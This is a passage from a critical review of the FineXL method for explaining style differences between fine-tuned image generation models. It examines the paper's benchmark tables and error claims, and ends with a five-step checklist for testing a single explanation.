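| VisDiff | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GSCLIP | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o asked for aspects and scores | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chg2Cap | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Diff Caption | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Random order | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Diff Caption and Chg2Cap perform at or close to chance. Each describes a single pair of images, so there is little reason to expect either to rank ten models.

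VisDiff and GSCLIP do better than chance, but so can a method that gives all ten models the same score. If tied models share a rank, each receives the middle rank of 5.5, and the average error is 2.5, lower than for guessing. Wang and Gao do not explain how they handled ties. If they used shared ranks, VisDiff's and GSCLIP's results for style transfer are no better than that method's.

FineXL has the lowest error on all three datasets, but Wang and Gao's claim that it reduces the error by 56% on both synthetic and real-world data is misleading. That figure is correct for the synthetic styles, where the error falls from 1.6 to 0.7. The reduction is 36% for WikiArt and 24% for style transfer, where the best alternative is GPT-4o with an error of 2.1. With two other types of generator, a GAN and an autoregressive model, FineXL's error was 21% to 40% lower than that of the best alternative across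 the three datasets.

The synthetic styles are probably the easiest for FineXL because Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated them from written style descriptions, so a short phrase is bound to fit each one. A WikiArt painter's style didn't come from a written description, and FineXL's error is twice as high on the WikiArt styles.

Wang and Gao also varied the number of levels on the synthetic data. FineXL's error rose from 0.2 with three levels to 0.7 with ten, but random ordering's error also rose, from 0.9 to 3.3, and FineXL's error stayed at about a fifth to a quarter of it throughout. VisDiff's error matched FineXL's with three levels but was about half of random ordering's with ten. This is good evidence that FineXL's scores help with fine distinctions and add little when the only choice is between none, some and a lot.

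However, the comparison puts VisDiff and GSCLIP at a disadvantage because they output text. GPT-4o had to read each description and assign a level from 1 to 10, which is guesswork if the text contains no word such as "slightly" or "very". VisDiff also computes a separation score for every description, so a fairer test would be to rank the ten models by their scores for one fixed description, such as "cartoon style".

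An even simpler baseline is the length of the mean embedding shift, which uses no words and should grow with training as the levels do. If it ranked the models as well as FineXL, the ranking test would not measure the quality of FineXL's explanations. Wang and Gao don't report this comparison.

The FineXL paper tests the proposed concepts separately. For each of the 15 synthetic styles, GPT-4o received the concepts that a vision-language model had proposed and had to pick the matching style description from a list of 15. It picked correctly for 14 styles when GPT-4o had proposed the concepts, for 12 when Qwen2-VL had, and for 10 when Llama 3.2 had. Random guessing would get one right on average. The proposed concepts were therefore informative, although GPT-4o may find its own wording easier to recognise. The test uses the concepts before FineXL filters and scores them, so it doesn't show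 whether the right ones end up with the highest levels.

### Mixtures of two styles

In a harder test, each model has learned two styles in different proportions. A method has to identify the right mixture from the six described earlier, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

Wang and Gao report percentages such as 94.4% and 77.8%. All of them fit a test of 18 models per dataset, perhaps three pairs of styles with six mixtures each. The results are easier to judge as counts, which for these two percentages would be 17 and 14 out of 18.

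| Method | Synthetic styles | Style transfer | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| VisDiff | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| GSCLIP | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-4o asked for aspects and scores | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Chg2Cap | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Diff Caption | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Guessing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

FineXL got 50 of the 54 models right and VisDiff got 45. FineXL led by three models on the synthetic styles and by one on each of the other datasets. At best for FineXL, it was right on every model that VisDiff got right, plus five more. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same method about 6% of the time.

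Wang and Gao also claim that FineXL at least halves the error. This is true for the synthetic styles, where the number of mistakes falls from four to one, and for style transfer, where it falls from two to one. It is not true for WikiArt, where mistakes fall by only a third, from three to two, and accuracy rises from 83.3% to 88.8%.

All the methods do better than chance here, including the two that failed to rank the training levels. That isn't hard, because three of the six mixtures are easy to recognise. One model learned only from base-model images, and two learned a single style at full strength. A method that recognised these three and guessed among the others would get four out of six right on average, or 12 out of 18. GPT-4o's results are close to that, so they are only weak evidence that it can tell the half-strength mixtures apart. FineXL and VisDiff do clearly better.

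The test has only three levels per style, and VisDiff also did as well as FineXL on three levels of a single style. Wang and Gao expect FineXL's lead to grow with more aspects and levels. That is plausible given the ranking results, but they did not test it.

### Scores that rank but do not measure

In the moustache test described earlier, FineXL's scores for the five editing strengths were 0.04, 0.34, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. They are in the right order, so they would get a perfect score on a ranking test.

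But because the scores rise unevenly, small errors matter much more at the top of the scale. If each score could be off by 0.05, the first two strengths would still be easy to tell apart, but the last three could easily change order.

Equal increases in editing strength may not add equal amounts of moustache either. The faces may have had full moustaches by the third strength, leaving little to add. To find out, the researchers could ask people to rate how much moustache each picture shows and compare FineXL's scores with those ratings.

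For facial features, FineXL's average ranking error was 0.3, compared with 0.8 for GSCLIP and 0.9 for VisDiff. Ordering the five levels at random would give an average error of 1.6. FineXL made no mistakes in the series with published scores, so its errors must have come from other series. These results are encouraging evidence that the method works for more than art styles, but the test used edited faces, not a model that had learned someone's face from photographs.

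### Whether explanations help people choose

Wang and Gao present FineXL mainly as a way to help people choose among fine-tuned models. Their tests simulate that choice by checking whether the scores lead to the correct level or mixture. They report no study in which people used the explanations.

A correct explanation could still be unhelpful. One person may take "abstract" to mean geometric shapes and another to mean loose brushwork. Many people may find six sample pictures quicker and clearer than a list of scores. A simple study would ask people to choose a model for a given purpose, showing some only sample pictures and others the pictures and the explanation. If the second group doesn't choose better or faster, the explanation is of little use to them, even if it is accurate.

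### A checklist for a single explanation

Benchmarks measure how often a method is right on average. Someone with an explanation of one particular model also needs to know whether that explanation is right. These five checks don't require a known answer:

1. **Try new prompts.** Set aside half of the prompts before starting, and use them only to test the finished list of words. The best of 30 candidate descriptions will often owe part of its score to luck, and new prompts remove that advantage. It is even better if they are of a different kind, such as users' prompts after plain captions. If "grainy" holds for portraits but not landscapes, the explanation should include that restriction.

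2. **Run a seed-only control.** Give the whole method two sets of base-model images that differ only in their seeds, and see what it reports. Laria and colleagues used such a control for their sparse-autoencoder scores, but it is just as important for words. FineXL needs it because the VLM must name a difference for every pair, and because the stopping threshold is a fraction of the shift's length. The program will therefore try to explain 80% of a shift that is pure noise. Repeat the control 20 times and record the level of each word in the final explanation. If nothing had changed, the real level of a given word would exceed all 20 control levels only about one time in 21.

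3. **Add invented attributes.** Put about 20 false candidates through the same scoring as the real ones. Half can be things that appear in neither model's pictures, such as "made of knitted wool". The others should be things that appear equally often in both, because these are harder to reject. Any real candidate that scores no higher than the best false one should go.

4. **Ask people to match explanations to pictures without knowing the answer.** Show them one explanation and unlabelled pictures from four fine-tuned models, and ask which model it describes. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and nine or more correct answers out of 20 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The wrong options need to be plausible, as in *VDiff-Bench* (2026), a multiple-choice test for VLMs in which people verified the answers and no AI judge is necessary. If one model draws watercolours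 and the other three produce photographs, even "a modern artistic style" will be enough. Including the same style at two different strengths also tests the levels.

5. **Use a second encoder.** CLIP often both selects an explanation and scores it, so the same blind spot can affect both steps. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, used one CLIP model to choose SCOPE's prompts and to measure its success, and they list independent encoders and human evaluation among the work still to do. DINOv2 is a good alternative because it learned without captions. It has no text encoder, so testing "grainy" takes an extra step. Generate base-model images with and without "grainy" in the prompt, and compute the average difference between their DINOv2 embeddings. Then check whether the fine-tuned model's shift in DINOv2 points in a similar direction, and more so than it does for invented attributes. This works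 only if the base model can draw what the word describes.
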